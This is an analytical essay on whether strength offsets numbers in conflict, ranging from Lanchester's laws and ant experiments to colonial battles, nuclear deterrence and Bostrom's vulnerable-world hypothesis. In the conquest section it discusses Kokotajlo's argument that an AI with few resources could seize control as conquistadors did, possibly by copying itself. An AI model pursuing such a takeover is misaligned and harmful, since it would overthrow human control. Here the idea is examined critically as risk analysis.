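*Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) shows that the battlefield affects how far numbers can offset individual strength. In the strategy game *Age of Empires II*, nine Teutonic Knights, a strong infantry unit, could beat up to 50 weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen on a featureless map, and up to 70 on a map where water barriers kept the swordsmen from surrounding them. The researchers then put 20 Australian meat ants in plastic containers with up to 200 Argentine ants, which are much smaller and always lose a duel with a meat ant. Fewer meat ants died in containers with narrow wooden strips glued to the floor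 than in empty ones.

The direction of the effect is clear in both halves of the study, but its size is modest. If battles on the open map had followed the square law exactly, nine knights beating 50 swordsmen would imply that each knight was worth about 31 swordsmen. A complete change to the linear law would then have let the nine knights beat nearly 280, well above the observed 70. The ant experiment compared deaths among the meat ants and doesn't establish an exponent. The game is weaker evidence than the ants because its programmers decided how its soldiers fight, even if they did not program Lanchester's laws into it.

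Wills and Suarez (2013), in *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, reported similar results for fire ants. They matched colonies by total body weight, setting many small workers against fewer large ones. More large workers died in open arenas, where small ones could attack them simultaneously, than in tunnels. Deaths in the colonies of small workers did not differ significantly between the two settings.

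If numbers matter so much, we might expect evolution to favour soldiers that take few resources to produce, and to some extent it has. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies*, measured the outer skeleton, or cuticle, in X-ray scans of 880 specimens from 507 species, nearly all of them ants. The cuticle made up between 6.6 and 35 per cent of a worker's body volume. Workers in species with larger colonies had thinner cuticles for their size. These workers were, if anything, larger, although an earlier hypothesis had predicted that they would be smaller.

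Evan Economo, the study's senior author, mentioned Lanchester's laws in the University of Maryland's announcement of the findings, *Ant Societies Rose by Trading Individual Protection for Collective Power*. But the study compared species and staged no fights. Armour also protects against disease and drying out, and it uses up scarce nitrogen. A colony whose workers take few nutrients to produce may do well because it can replace them, whatever happens in battle. Statistical models in which thin armour led to large colonies did only slightly better than models in which large colonies led to thin armour. The finding is consistent with numbers having a high value, but the study did not measure how high that value is.

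*Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews quantitative studies of social animals and reports that larger groups usually win. Vervet monkeys are one exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and more dispersed groups were less likely to win. None of this work supports a general exponent of two. The ratios studied were also modest, at most ten to one in the ant and termite experiments with reported numbers, so applying the results to one against 1,000 is extrapolation.

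### Why human battles fit the laws poorly

Lanchester built his models for human war, but they fit the records of real battles poorly. Johnson and MacKay call the evidence for the square law in battle outcomes "scant". A 1954 analysis seemed to support the law, but later studies found that land, air and combined-forces battles were usually closer to the linear law. Adams and Mesterton-Gibbons reached a similar conclusion even for battles in which one side could have concentrated its attacks.

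One reason is that commanders on the smaller side try to avoid square-law conditions, for example by fighting in a narrow pass or with their backs to a wall. Soldiers under automatic fire also lie down and shoot badly. Johnson and MacKay cite a study of troops in training in which this could make the hits a force took proportional to its own numbers, which pushes the result towards the linear law. The American modeller Joshua Epstein objected that in Lanchester's equations armies never withdraw, so they cannot trade ground for time, and each extra attacker is always as useful as the one before. None of the equations describes what happens after one side turns to run, which is when most deaths in hand-to-hand battles occurred.

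Johnson and MacKay nevertheless use two fights in Wyoming to illustrate the models. In 1866 about 2,000 Sioux surrounded 81 American cavalrymen under Captain William Fetterman and killed them all. The next year about 1,000 attacked Captain J. N. Powell, who had 26 soldiers and a few armed civilians inside a ring of wagons. The attackers came up a narrow ravine, where the men in front blocked the shots of those behind, and after several hours they withdrew. Terrain plausibly explains the difference, but Powell's soldiers also had new breech-loading rifles and several thousand rounds.

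### Battles across a technical gap

The battle of Omdurman, in Sudan, is probably the best-known case of an army with better technology defeating a larger one. On 2 September 1898 about 26,000 British, Egyptian and Sudanese troops under Herbert Kitchener faced some 52,000 soldiers of the Mahdist state. Kitchener had artillery, Maxim machine guns and gunboats on the Nile. Most of the Mahdist soldiers had spears, swords or older rifles, and they attacked over open ground. About 11,000 Mahdist soldiers died, compared with 48 of Kitchener's troops.

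If we put those deaths into Lanchester's equations, we find that Kitchener's soldiers were on average more than 200 times as effective as their opponents under the linear law and about 400 times as effective under the square law. Under the square law, the Mahdists would have needed an army 20 times the size of his to have an even chance. That is more than half a million people, which was more than their state could put in the field.

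Kitchener's advantage depended on fighting at a distance. Twenty-one of his 48 dead came from the 21st Lancers, a cavalry regiment that charged what looked like a small group and found a much larger force hidden in a dry watercourse. For a few minutes the lancers had to fight hand to hand, where machine guns and gunboats could not support them.

The standard counterexample is Isandlwana, in Zululand. On 22 January 1879 about 20,000 Zulus, most armed with spears and some with old muskets, attacked a camp of about 1,800 British and colonial troops. The defenders had modern breech-loading rifles and two field guns, but they had spread out in a long thin line in front of the camp. The Zulus went round both ends of the line and killed about 1,300 of the defenders, while losing perhaps 1,000 of their own men.

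Later that day, up to 4,000 Zulus attacked the mission station at Rorke's Drift, a few miles away. About 150 defenders, some of them hospital patients, held it through the night with the same model of rifle, behind walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes. Seventeen defenders and at least 350 Zulus died. Under the square law, these losses would make a British soldier about 13 times as effective as a Zulu at Isandlwana and about 560 times as effective at Rorke's Drift. Under the linear law, the figures are about 0.8 and 21. The casualty counts are uncertain, but probably not by enough to explain the difference between the two battles. Under either law, the soldiers' ability would have to have changed more than tenfold within hours, when the main changes were walls and a shorter line.

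The size of a technical gap, then, depends on whether the comparison is between the forces in one battle or between the states behind them. Isandlwana shows that spearmen could beat riflemen when they outnumbered them by about 11 to one and could surround them. But the Zulu kingdom's numbers did not restrain the British for long, because Britain was an industrial empire that could replace a lost battalion. It sent reinforcements, and in July it defeated the Zulu army at Ulundi and broke up the kingdom.

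The battle of Cajamarca barely tested the Inca advantage in numbers. On 16 November 1532, Francisco Pizarro, with 168 Spaniards, captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the Peruvian town while an army of tens of thousands camped nearby. Atahualpa entered the town square with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed or lightly armed. The Spaniards were waiting in the surrounding buildings and attacked by surprise with guns, horses and steel swords. They killed perhaps 2,000 people or more, many of them trapped in the square, and lost no men.

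W in Lanchester's equations includes only those who fight, so the enormous ratio of the Inca army to Pizarro's 168 men overstates the odds he faced. The army outside the square did not join the battle, and Atahualpa, once taken hostage, ordered his commanders not to attack. To keep those soldiers out of the fight, Pizarro needed surprise, an understanding of how much depended on Atahualpa, and weapons good enough to win in the square.

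### Conquest by small forces

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used Pizarro's success as one of three cases in an argument about small, capable groups. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and by 1521 the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had fallen. Afonso de Albuquerque, the Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515, usually with one or two thousand men. Kokotajlo stressed that these groups had a tiny share of the world's resources and that their technology was better than their opponents' but not hugely so. They knew little about the places they invaded, and they quarrelled among themselves. He concluded that a small force can occasionally take over a large region quickly, and that an AI with few resources at first might do so too. (An AI that could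 run many copies of itself might not stay outnumbered for long.)

Kokotajlo's claim is stronger than Omdurman supports. If it is right, a moderate lead in weapons, planning and diplomacy may be enough, even without a gap of several hundredfold in battle.

The main reply is that the conquerors were not so few. The historian Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) against the picture of a handful of exceptional Spaniards defeating empires. Native allies made up most of Cortés's army, above all the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs. Restall gave most weight to disease, divisions among native peoples and steel weapons, and much less to guns and horses. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father, and the Inca empire was just coming out of a civil war between Atahualpa and his half-brother.

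The course of the Mexican campaign supports Restall and shows that numbers still counted. At the end of June 1520 the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan and killed several hundred Spaniards, even though the Spaniards already had steel, guns and horses. When he besieged the city the following year, 13 small warships on the lake helped him, but smallpox had also killed a large part of the population, including the new ruler, and tens of thousands of allies were fighting beside him.

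Disease cannot explain Afonso's conquests, since the peoples around the Indian Ocean had long lived with the same infections as Europeans. After readers pressed the point about epidemics, Kokotajlo kept his conclusion but narrowed it to hold at least in times of disruption. Political division did help the Portuguese. A local privateer named Timoji encouraged Afonso to attack Goa and helped him take it. Afonso also took only ports that he could reach and supply by sea, where Portuguese ships and cannon gave him his greatest advantage, and he did not try to conquer the Indian interior.

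Choosing three famous successes also leaves out the failures. Pánfilo de Narváez landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, with much the same equipment as Cortés had, and only four of them reached Mexico. Kokotajlo claimed only that such conquests are sometimes possible, which is consistent with these failures, but they suggest that a moderate technical lead needs favorable circumstances to win.

The remaining dispute is over whether to count the allies as luck or as part of the Spaniards' capability. If they were luck, the Spaniards won because they arrived in a divided country. The other view is that the ability to find and use a division is itself a capability, as Kokotajlo assumed when he counted diplomatic skill among the conquerors' advantages. On that view, numbers are a less reliable check than Lanchester's equations imply, since W is not fixed and some of the weak may fight for the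 strong. The strong party then also has a reason to keep those people alive for as long as it needs them. The Tlaxcalans kept some self-government under Spanish rule, while Spain broke up the Aztec state.

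## Weapons of mass destruction and harm without victory

Kitchener had to defeat the Mahdist army before he could harm the city behind it, and Cortés destroyed Tenochtitlan only after a siege of nearly three months. An army protects the people behind it, at least until it loses. With some modern weapons, an attacker can kill the inhabitants of a city without first defeating its defenders, and perhaps even while losing the war.

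Destructive reach, the number of people one attacker or weapon can harm in a single act, is a more useful measure for these weapons than Lanchester's ratio α/β, which compares fighters. The argument's third premise was that, past some gap in capability, the strong can harm many others without suffering harm in return. Nuclear weapons support the claim about harming many people much better than the claim about avoiding harm in return.

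### What the class includes

The phrase "weapons of mass destruction" is older than the atomic bomb. *All Weapons of Mass Destruction Are Not Equal* (Macfarlane, 2005) traces it to a London newspaper, which used it in December 1937 in writing about air raids on Spanish cities with ordinary bombs. Diplomats adopted it after Hiroshima. In January 1946, the UN General Assembly's first resolution, *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised by the Discovery of Atomic Energy*, asked for proposals to remove atomic weapons and "all other major weapons adaptable to mass destruction" from national arsenals, without naming the other weapons.

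*New Types and Systems of WMD* (Zaleski, 2011) explains that the UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments defined weapons of mass destruction to settle which weapons fell outside its jurisdiction. Its definition, from August 1948, listed atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". According to TIME's *Apocalypse, Up-to-Date*, an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, had suggested including anything that could destroy life and property as a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake does. That would have made the amount of harm the test, but earthquakes vary so much that anyone applying it would first have had to choose a threshold.

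The clause about future weapons caused a long dispute. In 1975 the Soviet Union proposed banning new types in advance, and later suggested that these might include rays that damage the blood, low-frequency sounds that injure internal organs, and weapons that act on heredity. Western governments objected to a treaty against unspecified weapons and preferred to deal with each one as it appeared. Zaleski reports that experts told the negotiators in 1981 that nobody had reported any new weapons. Both sides accepted that prevention might be necessary but disagreed about whether it could begin before a specific weapon had been identified.

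A more common objection is that the 1948 list groups weapons of very different lethality. The physicist Frederick Lamb, in *A More Effective Approach to US Security* (2005), argued that only nuclear weapons can kill millions of people almost instantly and also destroy a country's infrastructure. He estimated that a 10-kiloton bomb would kill more than 100,000 people in a major city. (A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT.) A chemical attack might cause hundreds or perhaps thousands of casualties. A device that scatters radioactive material would probably injure nobody immediately, and Lamb called it a weapon of mass disruption. Negotiators in Geneva had concluded in 1970 that radiological warfare had little practical significance. According to the Wordorigins entry *weapon of mass destruction / WMD / conventional weapon*, arms-control staff in the Pentagon tried to discourage the term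 in the early 1990s for much the same reason.

Biological weapons are harder to classify. Lamb thought that a contagious and deadly disease could kill millions around the world, including the people who released it. Macfarlane compared published estimates for one agent that does not spread from person to person, and they ranged from 66 deaths per kilogram to 88 billion, more than ten times the number of people alive. Estimates that differ by nine orders of magnitude are of little use, and she concluded that there was too little evidence to put biological weapons in the same policy category as nuclear ones. She also expected vaccines, treatment and a good public health system to limit deaths in a country like the United States. That now looks too confident for contagious diseases, since Covid-19 killed more than a million Americans.

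Grouping the weapons together has practical effects. Macfarlane complained that the United States was spending over $7 billion a year on biological defence and less than $2 billion on preventing a nuclear attack, and that it had kept open the option of answering chemical weapons with nuclear ones. American criminal law defines the category much more broadly. After the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, prosecutors charged the surviving attacker with using a weapon of mass destruction, for two home-made bombs that killed three people. The same legal term covers acts whose death tolls differ by a factor of more than 10,000. Calling something a weapon of mass destruction therefore doesn't establish that its owner has a large capability advantage over anyone.

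### From energy to deaths

Lamb wrote that even a simple fission bomb can release a million times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but he did not specify which mass he meant. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tons and released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT, or roughly 3,400 times as much per kilogram of bomb. Ratios of a million or more are correct for the nuclear material that reacts, and for some later, much lighter designs.

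Whichever figure we use, it overstates the harm. An explosion spreads in three dimensions, while the people it can kill live on a surface. *The Energy from a Nuclear Weapon*, a page of the Atomic Archive, sets out the usual reasoning. The energy spreads into a volume that grows as the cube of the distance, so the distance at which the blast still has a given strength grows only as the cube root of the yield, Y, which is the energy released. The destroyed area grows as the square of that distance:

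area ∝ Y^(2/3).

The damage from a bomb's blast grows more slowly than its yield. If one bomb has a million times the yield of another, its blast reaches 100 times as far and destroys about 10,000 times the area.

Several small bombs therefore destroy a larger area than one large bomb of the same total yield. Dividing the yield equally among N bombs multiplies the destroyed area by N^(1/3), as long as the areas don't overlap. In the Atomic Archive's example, a one-megaton bomb destroys 80 square miles, and eight 125-kiloton bombs destroy 160. A hundred 10-kiloton bombs would destroy about 4.6 times as much area as the one-megaton bomb. This was one reason the nuclear powers developed missiles that carry several warheads.

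The two-thirds rule applies to blast. In clear air, the area in which heat causes burns and starts fires grows almost in proportion to the yield, so the rule understates the damage the largest bombs can do.

The number of deaths depends on how many people are inside the area a bomb destroys. The Nagasaki bomb had a yield of 21 kilotons and should have destroyed about 25 per cent more ground than the Hiroshima bomb, but by Macfarlane's figures it killed 70,000 people, compared with 140,000 at Hiroshima. It fell some way from the city centre, and hills protected some districts. If a bomb's blast extends well beyond a city, the additional area it destroys is mostly fields.

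Conventional weapons have also killed on this scale. American incendiary bombs killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo on one night in March 1945. That raid took about 280 bombers and 3,000 men, so each aircraft killed about 360 people on average. Five months later, one bomber with a crew of 12 dropped the Hiroshima bomb. The number of people one aircraft could kill had risen about 400-fold, and the energy it could deliver more than 2,000-fold. Macfarlane's test for a true weapon of mass destruction is whether one weapon can cause as many casualties as a raid like the one on Tokyo.

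### Putting swords and bombs on one scale

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure all weapons on a single scale. His 1964 report for the US Army, *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality*, introduced a Theoretical Lethality Index. According to *On Lethality*, he eventually defined lethality as a weapon's inherent capability to kill people or disable equipment, and took account of range, rate of fire, accuracy and mobility. The score is roughly the number of people a weapon could kill in an hour if they stood packed together in the open. In a table he published later, a sword scores about 20 and a one-megaton bomb about 700 million, which is more than 10 million times as high.

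The Dupuy Institute describes how, from the seventeenth century on, fear made soldiers spread out as weapons became more lethal. By Dupuy's estimates, an army of 100,000 occupied about one square kilometre in antiquity and nearly 3,000 in the Second World War. He therefore added an Operational Lethality Index, which the institute says was meant for comparing weapons across history. Once he allowed for dispersion, most of the increase in lethality before 1945 disappeared. By then, armies were losing a smaller share of their soldiers in a day's fighting than they had in the age of muskets.

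Any single score of this kind has to combine unlike things by judgement. It also leaves out the victims' ability to retaliate, which matters more than anything else in a nuclear war. In *Consistent Scoring of Weapons and Aggregation of Forces* (1997), James Taylor admired Dupuy's work but acknowledged that military operations researchers had not fully appreciated it.

For an attack on a city, though, the theoretical score may be less misleading than the operational one. Spreading out has protected soldiers for 300 years, but it gives civilians very little protection because their work and supplies depend on living close together. A city's residents are therefore a target much more like the packed crowd in Dupuy's calculation than any modern army is.

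### Hurting an enemy before defeating him

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling explained what nuclear weapons changed. He distinguished brute force, which takes or holds something regardless of what the enemy wants, from the power to hurt, which influences what the enemy chooses to do. Brute force works against floods and weeds as well as armies, but the power to hurt works only on someone who can suffer or has something to lose. It is most successful when the threat alone is enough.

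In Lanchester's square law, one side's fighting strength offsets the other's. Pain does not cancel, because a government that has lost a city does not get it back when its enemy loses one too. Two countries can therefore hurt each other terribly, even though at most one can defeat the other.

Schelling argued that it was possible to destroy a large part of humanity before nuclear weapons existed. Japan was defenceless by August 1945, and the United States could probably have killed the whole population of the Japanese islands without atomic bombs, through bombing, blockade, invasion and, if necessary, the deliberate spread of disease. He wrote that nuclear weapons can do little to defenceless people that an ice pick cannot. The United States had no reason to do this, and he thought it would also have lacked the persistence.

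The order of events had changed. Armies usually stood between the enemy and their own people, so each side had to beat the other's army before it could do anything decisive to the population. In the First World War, the Germans could not bayonet millions of French civilians while the Allied lines held. In the Second World War, aircraft and rockets began to get past the armies, but they carried too little. Schelling observed that the German V-2 rocket needed a payload worth carrying, and nuclear weapons provided one. A country could now devastate its enemy without first winning, and winning no longer guaranteed that it would escape devastation itself.

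Even before nuclear weapons, a much stronger side could harm its opponent without first defeating it, as Schelling's own examples show. In 1868 General Philip Sheridan planned attacks on the Cheyenne in their winter camps, when they could not move, instead of trying to bring their warriors to battle. British aircraft bombed Arabian tribesmen in the 1920s and 1930s to make them submit. Nuclear weapons extended this power to countries of nearly equal strength, and even to the side that was losing.

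The other change was speed. Schelling wrote that a catastrophic war could now fit into the time a man can stay awake. The two world wars ended before the victors had done all the harm they could, and surrender was the main limit on harm to civilians. If the worst can happen in the first few hours, countries have to restrain themselves during the war. There may also be little time to correct a mistake. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five approaching American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide that it was a false alarm.

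Schelling said that nuclear weapons make a fast war possible but not inevitable. If countries could drop only one bomb a day, he suggested, a nuclear war would look more like guerrilla terror on a huge scale. Having more time also doesn't ensure that people will use it well. Governments could have stopped the First World War at almost any point after the autumn of 1914, but they kept fighting for four years.

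### Massacres by hand

Past massacres support the point about ice picks. In September 1941, ten days after the German army took Kyiv, German units shot 33,771 Jews in two days at the Babi Yar ravine. In Rwanda in 1994, Hutu extremists organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. The killers used guns, but also many machetes and clubs.

The Rwandan genocide doesn't fit Schelling's sequence so well, because the government behind it was losing a civil war at the time. The killers needed physical control of their victims, which they had wherever the rebels had not yet arrived. Babi Yar is consistent with this, though there the control came from a military victory. An attacker with a nuclear weapon can kill people without first defeating their army or gaining physical control of them.

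Killing by hand also gives other people time to act, whereas nobody can interrupt an attack that destroys a city in a few seconds. The Rwandan rebels stopped the massacres in one district after another as they advanced, and some Tutsi survived by hiding until the rebels arrived. Foreign governments could have intervened too, but mostly chose not to.

It also takes many people. The political scientist Scott Straus estimated that roughly 200,000 Rwandans took part, so each killed only a few people on average. The organisers had to recruit or frighten many ordinary men into helping. An attacker who needs that many helpers can fail if they refuse, so this need looks like a serious check on mass killing.

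History gives less reason for confidence in this safeguard. Schelling thought that people would lack the stomach for such killing once the fury of war had passed, but a case described by the historian Christopher Browning suggests otherwise. In July 1942, a battalion of about 500 German reserve policemen, many of them middle-aged, received orders to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów. Their commander offered to excuse the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen accepted and others dropped out during the day, but the battalion still shot some 1,500 people. The need for many participants has probably prevented massacres by isolated fanatics, but it has not reliably stopped organised states.

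### Deterrence between unequal states

From August 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States had the kind of lead that the argument describes, because no other country could answer an atomic attack in kind. It did not use the bomb again, partly because of what its leaders wanted and partly because a monopoly on one weapon did not make it superior in every way that mattered. It had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in reply.

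Nuclear weapons let a weak state threaten a much stronger one that it could not defeat. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of that of the United States, and it would certainly lose a war between them. When Lamb wrote in 2005, North Korea had no missile that could reach the American mainland, but since 2017 it has tested several that probably could. It cannot conquer any territory in North America, but it might kill a million people there. This is the levelling effect that Hart thought atomic weapons might have. Nuclear weapons end rough equality by giving their owners power over everyone who lacks them, though a form of that equality returns among the owners.

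In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and must now be to avert them. To avert war, a country had to be able to retaliate after an attack. He also saw that having more bombs than an enemy would matter much less. If 2,000 atomic bombs are enough to destroy an enemy's economy, it makes little difference that the enemy has 6,000.

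Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, developed this into a general theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that when each side can absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, neither can win in any useful sense, and military superiority no longer brings its former political advantages. On this view, even a hundredfold lead is little help against an enemy who needs only a few surviving missiles, because the ratio between two arsenals matters much less than whether the smaller one can still destroy the attacker after a first strike.

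The missiles must therefore be able to survive a surprise attack, and a small arsenal is the easiest to destroy. Schelling compared the problem to a duel between two gunfighters in a Western town. Each can certainly kill the other, so whoever shoots first survives. If their guns were less deadly, a wounded man could still shoot back, and both might be more cautious. Deadlier weapons can thus encourage an attack if they can disarm the victim. The nuclear powers have put missiles in submarines largely to prevent this, since an attacker cannot count on finding them all.

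Schelling set out other requirements for deterrence. The threatening side needs to know what its opponent values. The opponent has to understand which act will bring punishment and believe that holding back will avoid it. A man who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply. A threat also fails when the two sides' interests are completely opposed, so that each gains whatever the other loses. Schelling's example was a driver who makes others give way by risking a collision. The threat works only if the other driver sees him and cares about being injured, so it fails against a vehicle with nobody in it.

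Deterrence requires an attacker whom the victim can identify and reach, and who has something to lose. When a state launches a ballistic missile, warning systems can detect where it came from within seconds. Lamb wrote that a bomb in a truck, a shipping container or a boat might not be traceable immediately, and he thought terrorists were less likely than states to fear retaliation. Biological attacks can be even harder to trace. Four years after somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists, Macfarlane wrote that the government still did not know who was responsible. In 2008 the FBI named a scientist at an army laboratory, who had just killed himself, but some experts still doubt the finding. A threat to destroy a country in return would have been useless against the anthrax attack.

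Nuclear weapons may also have made less difference than their theorists supposed. The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the Soviet Union and the United States would have stayed at peace without them, because both were fairly content with what they had after 1945 and remembered what a conventional world war was like. He compared conventional and nuclear war to jumping from a fifth-floor and a fiftieth-floor window. The second is worse, but anyone who finds life even slightly satisfying will avoid both.

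Jervis answered that nuclear devastation would be greater, would fall on both sides and would come very quickly. In earlier wars a government could hope to win with acceptable losses, as several governments hoped to in 1914 and again in 1939, only two decades after the First World War. This is a good reply, but history cannot settle the matter, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without nuclear weapons. The absence of a world war since 1945 is weak evidence for either man's theory, since very large wars are rare anyway.

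The dispute is about why powerful states have not attacked one another. If Mueller is right, the main reason is that their leaders did not want war, and deterrence has protected them less than it appears. He can hold this view and still accept that nuclear weapons could kill tens of millions of people in a day.

### Costly weapons and cheap ones

Nuclear deterrence might have been impossible if the bomb had been easy to make. In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell recalled a rumour from before Hiroshima that once physicists had split the atom, a lone lunatic in a laboratory might be able to destroy civilisation. Orwell thought the most urgent question about the bomb was how hard it was to make, and he concluded from President Truman's remarks that only three or four countries could make it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later based a thought experiment, "easy nukes", on the possibility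 that the bomb had been easy to make.

He proposed as a general rule that when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, the age tends towards despotism, and when it is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance. Tanks, battleships and bombers favour rulers, while muskets, rifles and hand grenades favour the many. He credited the flintlock musket, which almost any country could produce, with making the American and French revolutions possible. The bomb was the most expensive weapon yet, and he expected two or three huge states to agree tacitly never to use it on one another and to use it as a threat against peoples who could not retaliate. The result would be a permanent "cold war" and an end to successful revolt.

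Orwell was partly right. The United States and the Soviet Union faced each other in a cold war for four decades and never used the bomb on each other. But he was wrong about revolt. France tested its first atomic bomb in the Algerian desert in 1960 and gave up Algeria two years later. The United States left Vietnam without having used any of its thousands of nuclear weapons. Schelling's distinction helps explain why. Rulers generally want a country's people alive, and a bomb can destroy a village but cannot make its people work, pay taxes or inform on their neighbours.

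The rule has exceptions, as Orwell admitted it would. Ancient Athens depended on warships that were very expensive for a city of its size, yet its poor citizens gained political influence by rowing them. In Rwanda, the government used machetes and rifles, which are among the cheapest weapons, against a minority of its own people. The number of willing people a weapon needs may matter as much as its cost. A battleship needs a crew of more than a thousand, and a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon needs a handful, although many more people had to build the bomb.

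So far, only states are known to have built nuclear weapons. The American wartime project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, though later programmes had an easier task because others had already solved the main problems. Orwell worried about what states would do with this advantage, but it also helps deterrence, because a state has cities, a government and a known location. A group with no cities to lose might still buy or steal a weapon it could never have built. Lamb noted that the network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had traded in nuclear designs and materials, and he put preventing theft and sale well ahead of missile defence.

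## Lone attackers, small groups and rare extreme events

A terrorist with a stolen nuclear weapon would have the destructive power of a small nuclear state, but two police officers could still overpower him. His advantage over other people is limited to one task, and he may have to die to use it. The worry is more about how many such people there are than how strong each one is. If many people could afford a weapon of this kind, one of them would probably use it, even if all the others held back.

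### Cheap destruction

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, argued in *Strategic Terrorism* (2013) that the price of highly destructive weapons was already collapsing. He observed that for most of history, a more lethal weapon needed a larger industry behind it. A bronze sword required mining, smelting and casting, and a steel one also required hotter furnaces and a knowledge of alloys. The American atomic bomb project cost $2 billion, more than $26 billion in 2013 money, and was comparable in manpower and capital to the whole pre-war American car industry. He thought this expense had made the world safer, because very few governments could afford the most destructive weapons and each leader who controlled them had a large country to lose.

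In his view, the cost of killing had since fallen by many orders of magnitude within a generation, mainly because of advances in biology, so that a small team or even one person could kill millions. A stateless group is also harder to deter. Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people when he bombed a government building in Oklahoma City in 1995, and nobody would have thought it sensible to punish Pendleton, New York, where he grew up. Some terrorists even want reprisals against the people they claim to represent, because reprisals win them support.

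Orwell had thought that cheap weapons give ordinary people a chance against their rulers. Myhrvold considered what cheap weapons mean for their possible victims. But he supported his falling cost curve with examples rather than measured costs, and he was writing to persuade the American government to act. He thought terrorists would eventually get a nuclear bomb, and wrote that an optimist might expect the resulting attack to be another decade away. That decade ended in 2023 without such an attack, which is weak evidence against his sense of urgency.

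Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most careful version of the argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey, but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something that nearly everyone condemns, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a halving of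 world output lasting more than ten years.

In Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s discover that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with common household materials. They cannot persuade their colleagues to stop publishing without explaining why, and each explanation spreads the secret further. A government that closed the physics departments would leave many dismissed physicists wondering what the secret was. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people abandon others, and the survivors live without electricity or glass under constant surveillance.

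"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by Nick Bostrom, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would use a weapon of mass destruction even at high cost to themselves. They might act out of hatred, revenge, delusion, greed in an extortion plot, or a wish to see what happens. They may be a tiny fraction of humanity but still number in the thousands. If all eight billion people had access to such a weapon and one in a million used it each year, there would be about 8,000 attackers a year.

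The more harm a weapon does with each use, the harder it can be to make and still threaten civilisation. Bostrom compares two weapons that would each take five moderately skilled people a year to make. If the weapon is a bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, but if it is a disease that kills billions from a single release, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years. His threshold for deaths is 15 per cent of the world's population, or about 1.2 billion people. It would take 12,000 bombs, each killing 100,000 people, to reach that number, whereas one successful release of the disease would be enough. Fewer bombs might be needed to reach his economic threshold.

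Bostrom claimed only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls inventions of this kind "recipes for ruin". Arguments about human character cannot settle whether such an invention is physically possible.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more practical objection in a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He had yet to see a data series showing that guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, though people often warn that they do.

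Bostrom thought that general protection against easy mass destruction would need surveillance of everyone, everywhere, in real time. If one person in a million is dangerous, a screening test that wrongly flags one innocent person in a hundred would flag about 10,000 innocent people for each dangerous one. A government able to watch all its citizens all the time would also be far more capable than they are, so their safety would depend on its aims. More limited measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, avoid most of these problems but protect only against dangers that somebody has already thought of.

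### The chance that at least one person acts

Suppose that N people have access to a weapon and that each has a chance p of using it in a given year. If their decisions are independent, each holds back with probability 1 - p, and all of them hold back with probability (1 - p)^N. The chance that at least one acts is therefore

1 - (1 - p)^N.

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 - e^(-pN), so the result depends only on pN, the expected number of attackers per year. The table uses p = one in a million.

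| People with access | Risk in one year | Risk in ten years | Risk in one year if one attempt in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 99.995% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | almost 100% | 9.5% |

Airline pilots offer a rough check on the illustrative figure of one in a million. About 300,000 people flew airliners in the 2010s, and each could kill everyone on board. Investigators concluded that two pilots deliberately crashed airliners in that decade, one in Namibia in 2013 and one in the French Alps in 2015, killing 181 other people. That is two cases in about three million pilot-years, or one pilot in 1.5 million each year. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because there were only two cases and some other crashes remain unexplained. Airlines also screen their pilots, so the rate in the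 general population might be higher. But if a million people could each kill everyone in a city, a similar rate would be alarming.

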